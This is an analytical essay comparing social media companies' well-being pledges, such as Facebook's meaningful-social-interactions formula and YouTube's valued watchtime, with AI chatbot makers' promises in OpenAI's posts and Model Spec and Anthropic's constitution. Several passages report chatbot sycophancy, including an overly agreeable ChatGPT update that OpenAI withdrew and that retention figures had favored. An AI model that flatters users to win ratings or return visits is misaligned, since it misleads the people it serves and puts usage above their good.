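# What social media's well-being pledges predict about AI chatbot makers' promises

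## What the platforms and the chatbot makers promised

A well-being pledge is a company's public statement that its product will serve users' long-term good, even if people use it less as a result. Facebook made the best-known one in the winter of 2017–18, when it promised to focus less on how long people stayed on the site and more on whether that time did them any good. YouTube, Instagram and TikTok followed with break reminders, time limits and special accounts for teenagers. Since 2025, the makers of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have made similar promises.

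Both groups make their promises under growth pressure, the push from investors, rivals and internal targets to raise usage or revenue. The platforms' record now covers about eight years, and leaks, trials and settlements have made much of it public. The chatbot makers' record is short and mostly private, though their audience is already comparable in size. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The assessment comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing group at the children's media organization Common Sense Media. In the institute's own survey, 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot.

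### How companies measure use

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by time spent, clicks, comments, messages sent, and return visits. Suppose a chatbot for cooking advice has 100,000 registered users. If 40,000 of them open it one Monday, it has 40,000 daily active users that day. If 20,000 of those people open it again the following Monday, its one-week retention (the share of users who come back after a set period) is 50%.

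The team now wants to try a version that ends every answer with an offer to plan tomorrow's dinner. It runs an A/B test, in which a random half of users get the new version, the rest keep the old one, and the team compares the two groups' behavior. Say retention is 55% with the offer and 50% without it. Because the groups are large and were chosen at random, the team can attribute the difference to the offer. It still doesn't know whether anybody ate better, or whether people came back because the offer was useful or because it was hard to ignore. If retention is the goal metric, the number the company uses to judge the team's work and decide whether to accept its changes, the offer will probably go out to everyone.

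A default is the setting a user has without choosing anything. A break reminder reaches far more people if the cooking company switches it on by default, because everybody then sees it until they turn it off. If the company leaves it switched off in a settings menu, only the people who go looking for it will see it.

Chatbot developers train a model, the program that produces the answers, partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score, called the reward signal, can come from users' thumbs-up ratings, from paid raters, or from another model that compares answers with written principles. If the cooks press thumbs-up more often when the chatbot praises their soup, and the company trains on those ratings, the chatbot will praise their soup more often. This is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users beyond what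 is true or good for them. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that an update earlier that year had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and that the company had withdrawn the update and changed how it uses feedback.

Well-being pledges differ a good deal in how much they commit a company to. Some name a measurable act that an outsider can check, such as a payment or a cut-off date. Others set a default. Some are training aims, which describe how a developer wants its model to behave but don't guarantee that training will succeed. Others only state an intention, without committing the company to any specific action.

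### "Time well spent"

The phrase "time well spent" came from Tristan Harris, a former "design ethicist" at Google. In 2013 Harris circulated a slide deck at Google arguing that the company should respect users' attention, and after leaving led a campaign called Time Well Spent. The campaign argued that apps compete for attention with tricks such as autoplay and endless notifications, and that companies count the resulting hours as success. Harris wanted companies to ask whether people, looking back, were glad they had spent the time.

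Facebook took up the idea in December 2017 in *Hard Questions*, a blog post by its director of research, David Ginsberg, and the social psychologist Moira Burke. They wrote that whether time on social media is bad for people depends on how they use it. Passive use, scrolling and reading without interacting, tends to leave people feeling worse, they said, while active use, especially exchanges with close friends, is linked to better well-being. The company was therefore working to make Facebook "more about social interaction and less about spending time". It had changed the News Feed to reduce passive consumption, "even if it decreases some of our engagement metrics in the short term".

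The research behind this was suggestive at best. One experiment had University of Michigan students either read Facebook for ten minutes or post and talk to friends there, and the readers were in a worse mood at the end of the day. This is causal evidence, but only about one day's mood. The main positive finding came from a study Facebook conducted with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, in which people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in loneliness and depression. In another study, people who clicked on about four times as many links as the average person, or liked twice as many posts, reported worse mental health. Ginsberg and Burke classed this as passive consumption, but it fits that category badly because pressing "like" is a small act of interaction, and Facebook's new ranking formula later counted likes among other interactions.

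The distinction between active and passive use was also commercially convenient, because comments and messages are engagement just as much as time spent is. A company that pursues interaction instead of time spent has changed the kind of use it wants, but it may still want at least as much of it.

Facebook made several kinds of promise in the December post. It pledged $1 million for research on media technologies and youth development, which is measurable. It launched Snooze, a button for hiding a person, page or group for 30 days, which had no effect until a user pressed it. The change to the feed was the promise that could really hurt Facebook's business, but the post gave no figure for how far engagement might fall or how long "the short term" would last.

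In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, used Harris's slogan, which Ginsberg and Burke had not used. He wrote that the company wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent". On January 11 he announced a feed that would favor friends and family over brands and news outlets, and told readers to expect time on the site and some measures of engagement to fall. This was a stronger statement than December's because it publicly predicted a loss.

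Even then, Facebook still used usage as a standard. The Associated Press, in *A look at Facebook's changes over the years in what you see* (2018), reported that the revised feed would highlight the posts people were most likely to engage with. It also reported that Facebook already defined a "meaningful" group as one in which a person spent at least 30 minutes a week. In this case the company was measuring meaningfulness by time spent, though the word sounded like an alternative to it. By that count, 130 million users belonged to meaningful groups, and the company wanted more than a billion by 2022.

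### The later platform pledges

The companies' announcements over the next six years mostly concerned features around the feed.

| Date | Feature | What the company promised | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | YouTube, "Take a break" | A reminder to pause after an interval that the user picks | Optional feature, off until the user switches it on |
| December 2021 | Instagram, "Take a Break" | A reminder after 10, 20 or 30 minutes of use, with prompts encouraging teenagers to turn it on | Optional feature, off until the user switches it on |
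| March 2023 | TikTok, daily screen time limit | A 60-minute limit on every account of a user under 18, who must enter a passcode to go on watching | Default |
| September 2024 | Instagram, Teen Accounts | Automatic placement of teenagers in private accounts with limits on messages, a reminder to leave after 60 minutes and muted notifications at night; under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen the settings | Default |

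In 2021 YouTube also moved from options to defaults, turning on break reminders for users aged 13 to 17. A default reaches people who would never have opened a settings menu, but that doesn't mean it changes their habits. Under the standard settings, a 15-year-old could get past any of these prompts and carry on.

The features also differ from Facebook's 2017–18 pledge, which was to change the feed itself and the goal it gave its product teams. A company can keep a promise to add break reminders while its teams still tune the feed for time spent.

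### OpenAI

OpenAI's post of August 4, 2025 is the closest a chatbot maker has come to Facebook's statement. The company wrote that its goal was to help people use their attention well, not to hold it. It said it would not measure success by time spent or clicks because it cared more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked.

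The next lines of the post are more useful for predicting what the company will do. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a form of engagement. A daily count of them is very close to daily active users, and tracking them over weeks measures retention. So the company disowned two measures of engagement and kept a third, which is the one with an established way of counting it. OpenAI says it cares more about whether people got what they came for, but in the post it gives no measure of this and says only that it is improving how it gauges long-term usefulness.

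OpenAI responds to this worry in the same post by saying that its goals and its users' goals coincide, because people whom ChatGPT truly helps will subscribe "for the long haul". The argument has some merit, since a subscriber who feels worse off can cancel, and OpenAI gains nothing obvious from an extra hour of a subscriber's chatting. But people may also keep returning and paying out of habit or emotional dependence, and a retention figure doesn't distinguish them from people ChatGPT helps. Facebook's phrase about "the short term" rested on a similar hope that what is good for users will eventually be good for usage too.

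Other parts of the post were more concrete. From that day on, ChatGPT would by default show reminders during long sessions. OpenAI didn't say how many minutes would trigger a reminder and said it would keep tuning the timing, so an outsider can confirm that the reminders exist but has no standard to judge them by. The post also set a training aim, that ChatGPT should help users think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend rather than give them an answer. The closing test, whether staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support, is an intention.

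On October 27, 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut responses falling short of the company's desired behavior by 65–80%. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, and this one added benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. This makes a training aim partly measurable. However, OpenAI defines the desired behavior itself, and the figure measures the quality of answers, not how long or how often people in distress use the product.

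OpenAI sets out its aims more permanently in its model specification, a developer's published document on how its AI should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company called it a formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI announced the current version, dated October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The last two bear most directly on well-being. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes them, supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care means attending to the circumstances of the people the model's work affects. Supporting agency is now also a default, meaning the model does it unless told otherwise.

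In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in substance. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases. Another objection is more relevant to well-being. OpenAI removed the separate "love humanity" and "be curious" sections when it retired its style guidance, and Mowshowitz replies that loving humanity was never a matter of style. The passages quoted in the comparison show that OpenAI prefers to rely on warnings against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and, equally, against one that privately decides what a person really wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about that regret as the user's decision. Applied to heavy use, this principle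 would let ChatGPT suggest that someone has been chatting for long enough but leave the choice to them, which would respect the user and reduce usage only slightly.

OpenAI presents all of this as a training aim. According to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), the company acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec and is exploring new training methods to close the gap.

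The wording is stricter for minors. OpenAI released its Spec for users under 18 in December 2025, as Curry reported in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (2025). By August 2026, the version that the Youth AI Safety Institute quotes barred the model from suggesting "that it has personal feelings for a U18 user", claiming to be conscious, implying that it has a body, or enabling first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if mild. These rules are still training aims, but anyone with a test account can chat with the model to check whether it follows them.

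OpenAI made part of this a default on August 18, 2026. In June, it had argued in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) that responsibility for young people's safety should not fall mainly on parents or on the young themselves, and that companies should build in safeguards by default. With *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it began automatically placing people in a protected version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. That version includes break reminders and a sensitive-content filter that the teenager cannot turn off. Other features are not automatic. Quiet Hours, for example, require a parent to link accounts and set them. OpenAI also promised that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in teenagers, and it has begun publishing under-18 test results in its system cards. The institute's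 testers later rated the product an unacceptable risk.

### Anthropic

Anthropic calls the specification for its model, Claude, a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on January 21, 2026, lists well-being among five things Claude should attend to in order to be helpful, along with a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards and autonomy. Claude should give weight to a person's long-term flourishing, avoid sycophancy, and not try to foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" where this is not in the person's genuine interest.

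The constitution treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and that is fine, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

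Askell and colleagues then make the comparison with earlier media themselves. They write that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment, which products optimized for engagement or attention can do. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" is, someone people return to because they value the friendship, not out of compulsion.

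That sentence addresses the weak point in OpenAI's post by separating two reasons for returning that a retention figure combines, but it offers no way to tell them apart in practice. The well-being passages contain no metric, no threshold and no amount of usage that Anthropic would be willing to lose. They describe a training aim, and Askell and colleagues concede that Claude's behavior might not always match the document's ideals. The web edition, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, carries the same warning. The document also acknowledges that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, which the company regards as central to its mission.

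A training aim can still affect a product more directly than a blog post does. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to rank the model's responses. Such rankings can supply a reward signal, so a sentence about flattery can, in principle, make flattering answers rarer. Facebook had no comparable way to feed the text of its 2017 pledge into its ranking system; its engineers first had to devise a metric for it. Readers can't tell from the constitution's well-being passages how strongly they influence Claude relative to the rest of its training. Anthropic has separately published test results on how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm and on how far the company has reduced sycophancy, which outsiders can compare from one model to the next.

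The promise is also limited in reach. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be adults, so it has no counterpart to OpenAI's teen defaults. Other companies build products on Claude and may adjust its default behavior within Anthropic's policies, so what their users get depends partly on those companies.

### Google, Meta and Character.AI

The other large chatbot makers have said less in general terms about flourishing. Google says it aims for the Gemini app to be as helpful as possible while avoiding outputs that could cause real-world harm. This stated intention covers what the chatbot produces but doesn't address how much people use it.

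Meta, Facebook's parent company, has moved from a broad aim to more specific measures. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote of a "personal superintelligence" that would help people become who they aspire to be. That October, Meta announced controls that would let parents switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, though the chats would stay on unless a parent acted. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to those characters until a new version was ready.

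Character.AI, whose users talk with invented personas, made the promise that is easiest to check, because it specified a date, an age group and a number of hours. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and limit it to two hours a day until then. Keeping that promise meant giving up conversations that young users plainly wanted to have, which adding a reminder or a sentence in a model specification does not require. Companies that need people to come back now have pledges of all these kinds in force, and the open question is which kinds last when keeping them reduces usage.

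## Turning a well-being promise into a number to maximise

Facebook's January 2018 promise was about the News Feed, which software assembles each time someone opens the app. To change what people saw there, engineers had to change the quantity the software was designed to maximise. Outsiders know in some detail how they did this because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and redacted copies reached Congress and the press in 2021.

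According to the documents, Facebook also made the change because users were posting and interacting less, a reason it rarely gave in public. Hagey and Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, such as a person's note about the death of their dog, had been declining for years. People inside the company feared that users might eventually leave altogether. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that Facebook's teams had never really worked out the cause, although they came to suspect that professionally made video was part of the problem.

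### The point system

In November 2017 the News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal and wanted a metric by the end of the year. The metric it created, meaningful social interactions (MSI), was a weighted count of likes, comments, shares and similar acts. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the leaked notes, describes how the team settled the weights in a little over a month.

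Part of the evidence came from a survey in which Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

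The team also used experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments to predict how many more original posts people would write. A comment that prompts its recipient to post again helps a company that is short of posts, even if the recipient feels no better for it. So the weights mixed what people found meaningful with what kept them posting, even before Facebook used them to rank anyone's feed. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society also pointed out to Metz that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A long insult could therefore count as much as a long message of congratulation.

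In the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", was worth 5, and so was a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, which meant it had roughly five or more different words or, for shares and messages, a photo or video. The reports differ on replies to event invitations. Metz gives 15 points for an RSVP, while Hagey and Horwitz give 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people were only members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

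Written as a weighted sum, a post's score is

$$\text{MSI} = \sum_{a}\sum_{r} w_a \, c_r \, n_{a,r}$$

where $n_{a,r}$ is the number of acts of type $a$ (likes, comments and so on) by people in relationship $r$ to the other person, $w_a$ is the points for that act, and $c_r$ is the closeness multiplier.

Facebook has to rank a post before it knows how a user will respond, so its ranking software uses predictions. Mosseri, then the head of News Feed, wrote in the public announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. With the weights above, a 10% chance that someone writes a significant comment is worth 3 points, as much as three certain likes. The real ranking score also included many other signals, so MSI alone didn't determine a post's place.

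Suppose two posts compete for the top of a feed. One is a friend's photo of a new baby, and only friends respond to it. The other is an angry post about a local school closing, and strangers join the argument. The multiplier for friends isn't in the documents, so this example uses 1.

| | Baby photo: friends | School post: friends | School post: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point) | 120 | 20 | 0 |
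| "Love" reactions (5 points) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| "Angry" reactions (5 points) | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Significant comments (30 points) | 6 | 8 | 32 |
| Points before adjustment | 400 | 310 | 1,110 |
| Closeness multiplier | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| MSI | 400 | 310 | 333 |

The school post beats the baby photo by 643 points to 400, although it drew only 100 responses to the photo's 146. The closeness multiplier works as Facebook intended, removing more than two-thirds of the strangers' points, but the strangers wrote so many comments that the school post still wins. Even with no points for angry reactions, the school post would lead with 548 points, nearly all of them from comments.

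The formula gives no extra points for anger itself. The baby photo would have scored 670 and won if nine more friends had written a full sentence of congratulation under it. Whether angry posts win in practice depends on whether quarrels get people to write more than good news does.

### The 50 million hours

On January 31, 2018, Facebook reported that people were spending about 50 million fewer hours a day on the site, a drop of roughly 5%. In its results statement, Facebook (2018) tied the drop to changes in the last quarter of 2017, in particular to showing fewer viral videos. News reports often linked it to the meaningful social interactions (MSI) ranking, which only launched in early 2018. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018), for example, attributed it to the shift toward posts from friends and family. The drop is therefore evidence that Facebook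 was willing to lose some usage in the name of time well spent, but it doesn't measure the effect of MSI.

Spread across Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users, the lost time came to about two minutes per person per day. That time also brought in relatively little money. In Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, finance chief David Wehner told investors that the company earned less per hour from passive video, and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said the effect on revenue was "certainly not clearly negative". Losing users would have worried investors more, and the number of daily users in the US and Canada did fall slightly, by 700,000 from the previous quarter. Wehner put this down partly to the quality changes.

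Some analysts doubted that Facebook had caused the whole decline. Brian Wieser of Pivotal Research had seen use falling in Nielsen's data for August and September 2017, before the changes, and thought the company was responding to a decline as well as encouraging one (Guynn, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg*, USA Today). The 5% figure was Facebook's own estimate of the changes' effect, and Zuckerberg didn't explain how the company had reached it.

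Leaked documents show the effect of MSI. In tests from August 2018, time on the platform fell as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook daily mostly improved, according to Hagey and Horwitz. Metz cites a more favourable internal note from November 2019, which says that daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds all rose in 2018. The findings on time may differ because one covers the whole platform and the other only the feed. In both accounts, the change was good for daily use, which mattered more to the business than time spent.

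### Publishers, parties and the angry reaction

Mosseri had warned publishers that their reach might fall, especially if people rarely reacted to or commented on their posts. BuzzFeed's traffic was 13% lower in the first half of 2018 than in the previous six months, and Breitbart's was 46% lower. Publishers could also see from his warning that they could avoid the loss by getting people to comment.

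That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook in an email that Hagey and Horwitz quote. A BuzzFeed post listing things white people are supposedly guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking the article or arguing with each other about race. Posts on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's own data scientists took up his complaint and wrote that their approach had had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

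Political parties gave similar accounts. In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Parties have reason to blame an algorithm for their own tone, but these accounts were unflattering to the parties themselves and came from several countries.

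Facebook also had evidence that didn't depend on anybody's complaints:

- In the summer of 2018, its data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse.
- In November 2018, a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The pattern held well beyond BuzzFeed, in a check of 13 other popular publishers and domains.
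- In 2019, data scientists found angry reactions to be "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content, as Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported in the Washington Post.

These are correlations, so we can't tell from them what the feed would have looked like without MSI. The outside data have the same limit. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) reported figures from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that engagement with stories was 50% higher in early 2019 than in 2018 and that "angry" was the top reaction to political content, but acknowledged that such stories might have risen without Facebook's help. The internal research did find one clear benefit: users found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. The researchers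 objected to the points for comments and reshares, which could outweigh closeness.

Facebook changed the formula repeatedly over the next three years.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | A reaction emoji falls from five times the value of a like to four |
| Spring 2020 | For political and health posts, Facebook cuts the points a post gets for predicted comments and shares further down a chain of reshares |
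| 2020 | All reactions fall to 1.5 times a like |
| September 2020 | "Angry" falls to zero, and "love" and "sad" rise to two likes |
| Around October 2020 | Single-character comments stop counting; until then a lone full stop had been worth 15 likes |

Executives turned down some broader fixes. Staff also planned to stop counting engagement bait and bullying toward the metric, according to the document list in Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Until such a filter worked, a bullying comment could count as a meaningful social interaction.

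Merrill and Oremus found in the documents that when Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change. In this case at least, the harm hadn't benefited the company. The same may not be true of the rest of the formula, because the angry reaction was already down to 1.5 points and was the least used of the six. Comments were worth far more, and reviving them was one of the purposes of the change, so Facebook would probably have lost something by cutting their weight.

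### Facebook's defense

In 2021, Facebook's spokespeople told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the feed had already factored in likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests before the launch. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* the same year, a spokesperson said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed, and that research showed that engaging with friends and family was better for well-being than the alternative.

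The point about polarization is fair, since nothing in the leaked material shows that a 2018 change to a feed divided whole countries. But Facebook's researchers claimed only that the formula favored divisive posts and that publishers and political parties were adapting to it. A long history of polarization doesn't contradict that claim. It could even make the problem worse, because a divided country has more arguments for the formula to reward.

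The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) raised a better objection to the coverage of the angry emoji. "Love" carried the same extra weight, and people clicked it about 25 times as often, 11 billion times a week against 429 million. So reactions overall pushed much more affection than anger up the feed. I think this is right about the average post. But it doesn't address the posts that worried Facebook's data scientists, because angry reactions were concentrated on those, and it leaves out the comments.

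Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* cautioned that journalists had been naive about the role that employees' internal posts play at Facebook. A worried memo by one data scientist isn't company policy. The leaked point values and the changes to them are firmer evidence, because they describe what the software did.

### Well-being or growth?

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being, and some evidence suggests that he and others meant it. He told investors that time spent would fall, which they don't like to hear, and the company had just accepted one such fall. The company also gave less weight to interactions between strangers, as its survey suggested it should. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video.

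The other reading is that Facebook wanted to revive engagement and described that goal in flattering terms. The decline of 2017 and the rush to have a metric by December fit this reading well. So do the weights Facebook set for products it was promoting. According to Merrill and Oremus, a live video could get up to 600 times the normal weight, and it is hard to see how Facebook could have derived that number from a survey about meaningful feedback.

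Most of the evidence fits both readings, because the two motives usually lead to the same decisions. The employee in the training video went on to say that people will probably leave an app that is bad for them. Facebook's response when MSI conflicted with usage is more informative. In April 2018 it found that reliance on MSI was "hurting" the number of daily Android users in India. The remedy that Metz found in the November 2019 note was to rely less on MSI and recommend more video, which was the passive consumption that the pledge had promised to reduce. Facebook was using such a mixture in 11 countries by the end of September 2018.

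Metz reports that by early 2019, ranking staff had decided that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits, and that ranking public content worked better. Their wording implies that growing sessions had been one of MSI's purposes. An internal announcement, the *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, lists MSI among "core growth metrics". My best guess is that Facebook chose which kind of engagement to pursue partly out of concern for well-being, then used usage figures to decide where and for how long to pursue it.

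### YouTube's surveys

YouTube has tried harder than Facebook to ask people what they thought of what they had just seen. It used to recommend videos largely by clicks, but concluded in 2011 that a click doesn't show that anyone watched, and added watch time in 2012. This became a company-wide "big, hairy, audacious goal" of more than a billion hours a day by 2016. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer questioned the YouTube engineering executive Cristos Goodrow about the goal. Goodrow answered that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time", Dawn reported.

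But people also sit through videos they don't like much, so YouTube began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never see a survey, so a model trained on the answers predicts their ratings. If someone watches a 40-minute video and gives it two stars, that adds 40 minutes to watch time and nothing to valued watchtime.

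Valued watchtime is a real improvement, but it has limits. It is still a quantity of time, so the longer of two five-star videos counts for more. A viewer can also honestly give five stars to each of nine videos and still wish they had stopped after the second.

The larger uncertainty is how much weight the surveys get. YouTube now gives its recommendation system two goals: to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. According to Search Engine Journal, YouTube manager Todd Beaupré said in 2025 that the system considers satisfaction surveys along with clicks and watch time. Neither account gives a weight. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether YouTube would keep a change that makes people watch 3% longer but rate what they watched slightly lower, which is the kind of case where the surveys would need to make a difference.

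### ChatGPT and the return visit

Meta still makes a simpler argument for using engagement as a guide. At the same trial, Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, on the assumption that people use valuable things more. Lawyers showed him documents that showed daily Instagram use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg's entourage threatened with contempt for wearing Meta AI glasses* (Munis, 2026) describes these figures as aims, while the Daily Journal calls them milestones projecting an increase, which could mean a forecast. Zuckerberg said Instagram had moved away from its earlier targets for time.

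OpenAI's August 2025 post made nearly the same case for tracking return visits to ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the New York Times that OpenAI had already hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). He said this was controversial at the time. Researchers who were used to judging a system by how impressive it was asked why it mattered whether people used it.

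By April 2025 the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team, and it counted in favor of the overly agreeable GPT-4o update that the company withdrew that month. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", but return rates probably can't show whether engagement is healthy. A teacher might open ChatGPT every day for a month to draft worksheets and get home an hour earlier. Someone who has stopped seeing his friends might open it every night that month to ask whether they are angry with him. Both would have perfect daily, weekly and monthly return rates.

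The metric can also miss success. Someone who uses ChatGPT to successfully contest a parking fine and then doesn't need it again for two months looks like a user OpenAI has lost. If less time in the product can be a good sign, as OpenAI says, fewer visits can be too.

Both companies start from a reasonable premise, that people tend to return to useful things, and then infer that the things people return to are useful. Returning is good evidence of usefulness only if there are few other reasons to return. That is probably true of a spreadsheet, but it's much less clear for a product that talks warmly to lonely people late at night. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those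 outcomes, since people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more. Either way, the heaviest users are a poor group to treat as the most satisfied, even though they look best on a usage chart.

### Why the number drifts from the aim

MSI became an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Suppose a post's score is $M = V + D$, where $V$ is the good it does people and $D$ is everything else that draws comments, including quarrels. As long as $D$ is about the same for most posts, ranking by $M$ is nearly the same as ranking by $V$, so a survey taken at that stage would make the metric look sound.

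Then the company ranks billions of feeds by $M$. The posts at the top now have extreme scores, many of them because of $D$. Publishers notice this, and because it's easier to start a quarrel than to improve somebody's life, they try to increase $D$, which further weakens the relationship between the score and well-being. The Polish party's estimate is consistent with publishers responding this way. Facebook's survey of 69,000 people covered interactions in 2017, before anyone had an MSI score to raise.

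Training on users' ratings can make a chatbot more flattering without any publishers being involved. Return rates act more slowly, since a company uses them to choose between a few finished versions. But each choice affects everyone who uses the chatbot, and outsiders can't compare the versions to see which one the company chose and why.

A company could guard against this with a second number that measures how users are doing, and a rule that lets that number block or reward a change. In the cooking example, it might ask users a month later whether they were glad they had spent time with the chatbot, and decide in advance not to release any version that lowers this score, however much it raises retention. Survey scores can also drift away from what they are meant to measure, but they are harder to raise by annoying users than retention is.

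Among the platforms, YouTube's valued watchtime comes closest to turning a well-being promise into a number to maximise. YouTube uses it in recommendations, so it can boost a video, though by how much is unknown. Zuckerberg told investors in January 2018 that Facebook would do something similar by measuring the interactions people "report to us" as meaningful. Facebook's leaked formula instead counted actions by type, and survey answers helped set the weight of each type.

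Neither OpenAI's August 2025 post nor the well-being passages of Anthropic's constitution include a metric that the company could use to block or reward a product change. OpenAI's benchmarks for emotional reliance and Anthropic's tests for sycophancy are more promising, because a developer can run them before a release and hold back a model that does badly. But they grade the model's answers, and a model can give blameless answers to someone who talks to it for six hours a day. Either company may have a better measure in private. The target that did become public, in an OpenAI memo of October 2025, was to raise daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

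## Launch decisions when a safer design lowers usage

A well-being score protects users only if someone can block or launch a product change because of it. That happens at the launch decision, when a company decides whether to release a tested change to all users. A team builds the change and runs an A/B test. Analysts report its effect on usage and revenue and, if anyone measured it, on users' well-being. Then a manager, a committee or the chief executive weighs the results. The decision is easy when the safer version is also more popular, so a company reveals its priorities when the safer version lowers usage.

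Companies usually know the cost in usage much more precisely than the benefit to users. Suppose a platform tries a gentler design on 10 million people and compares them with 10 million others. It records whether each of them opens the app on a given day, and 30% do. It also asks whether the app makes them feel worse about themselves, but only 10,000 people in each group answer, and 30% of those say yes. The smallest difference between the groups that analysts can reliably tell from chance is about

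$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of people (0.3 in both cases) and $n$ is the number in each group. That comes to 0.04 percentage points for usage and 1.3 points for the survey. If the design cut daily use from 30% to 29.9%, the analysts would see it. If it also spared one person in a hundred from feeling worse, which is 100,000 of the 10 million, the survey would more likely than not miss it.

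### The evidence about Meta

Between 2019 and 2021, Meta made at least four launch decisions about safer designs that lowered usage, and its opponents selected much of the evidence about them. School districts suing Meta and other platforms quote many internal messages and testimony in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), as does the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) in its complaint. Both filings often quote a single sentence from a long email. Meta replies in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) that the lawyers rely on "cherry-picked quotes" and that the full record will show it putting teenagers' safety ahead of growth.

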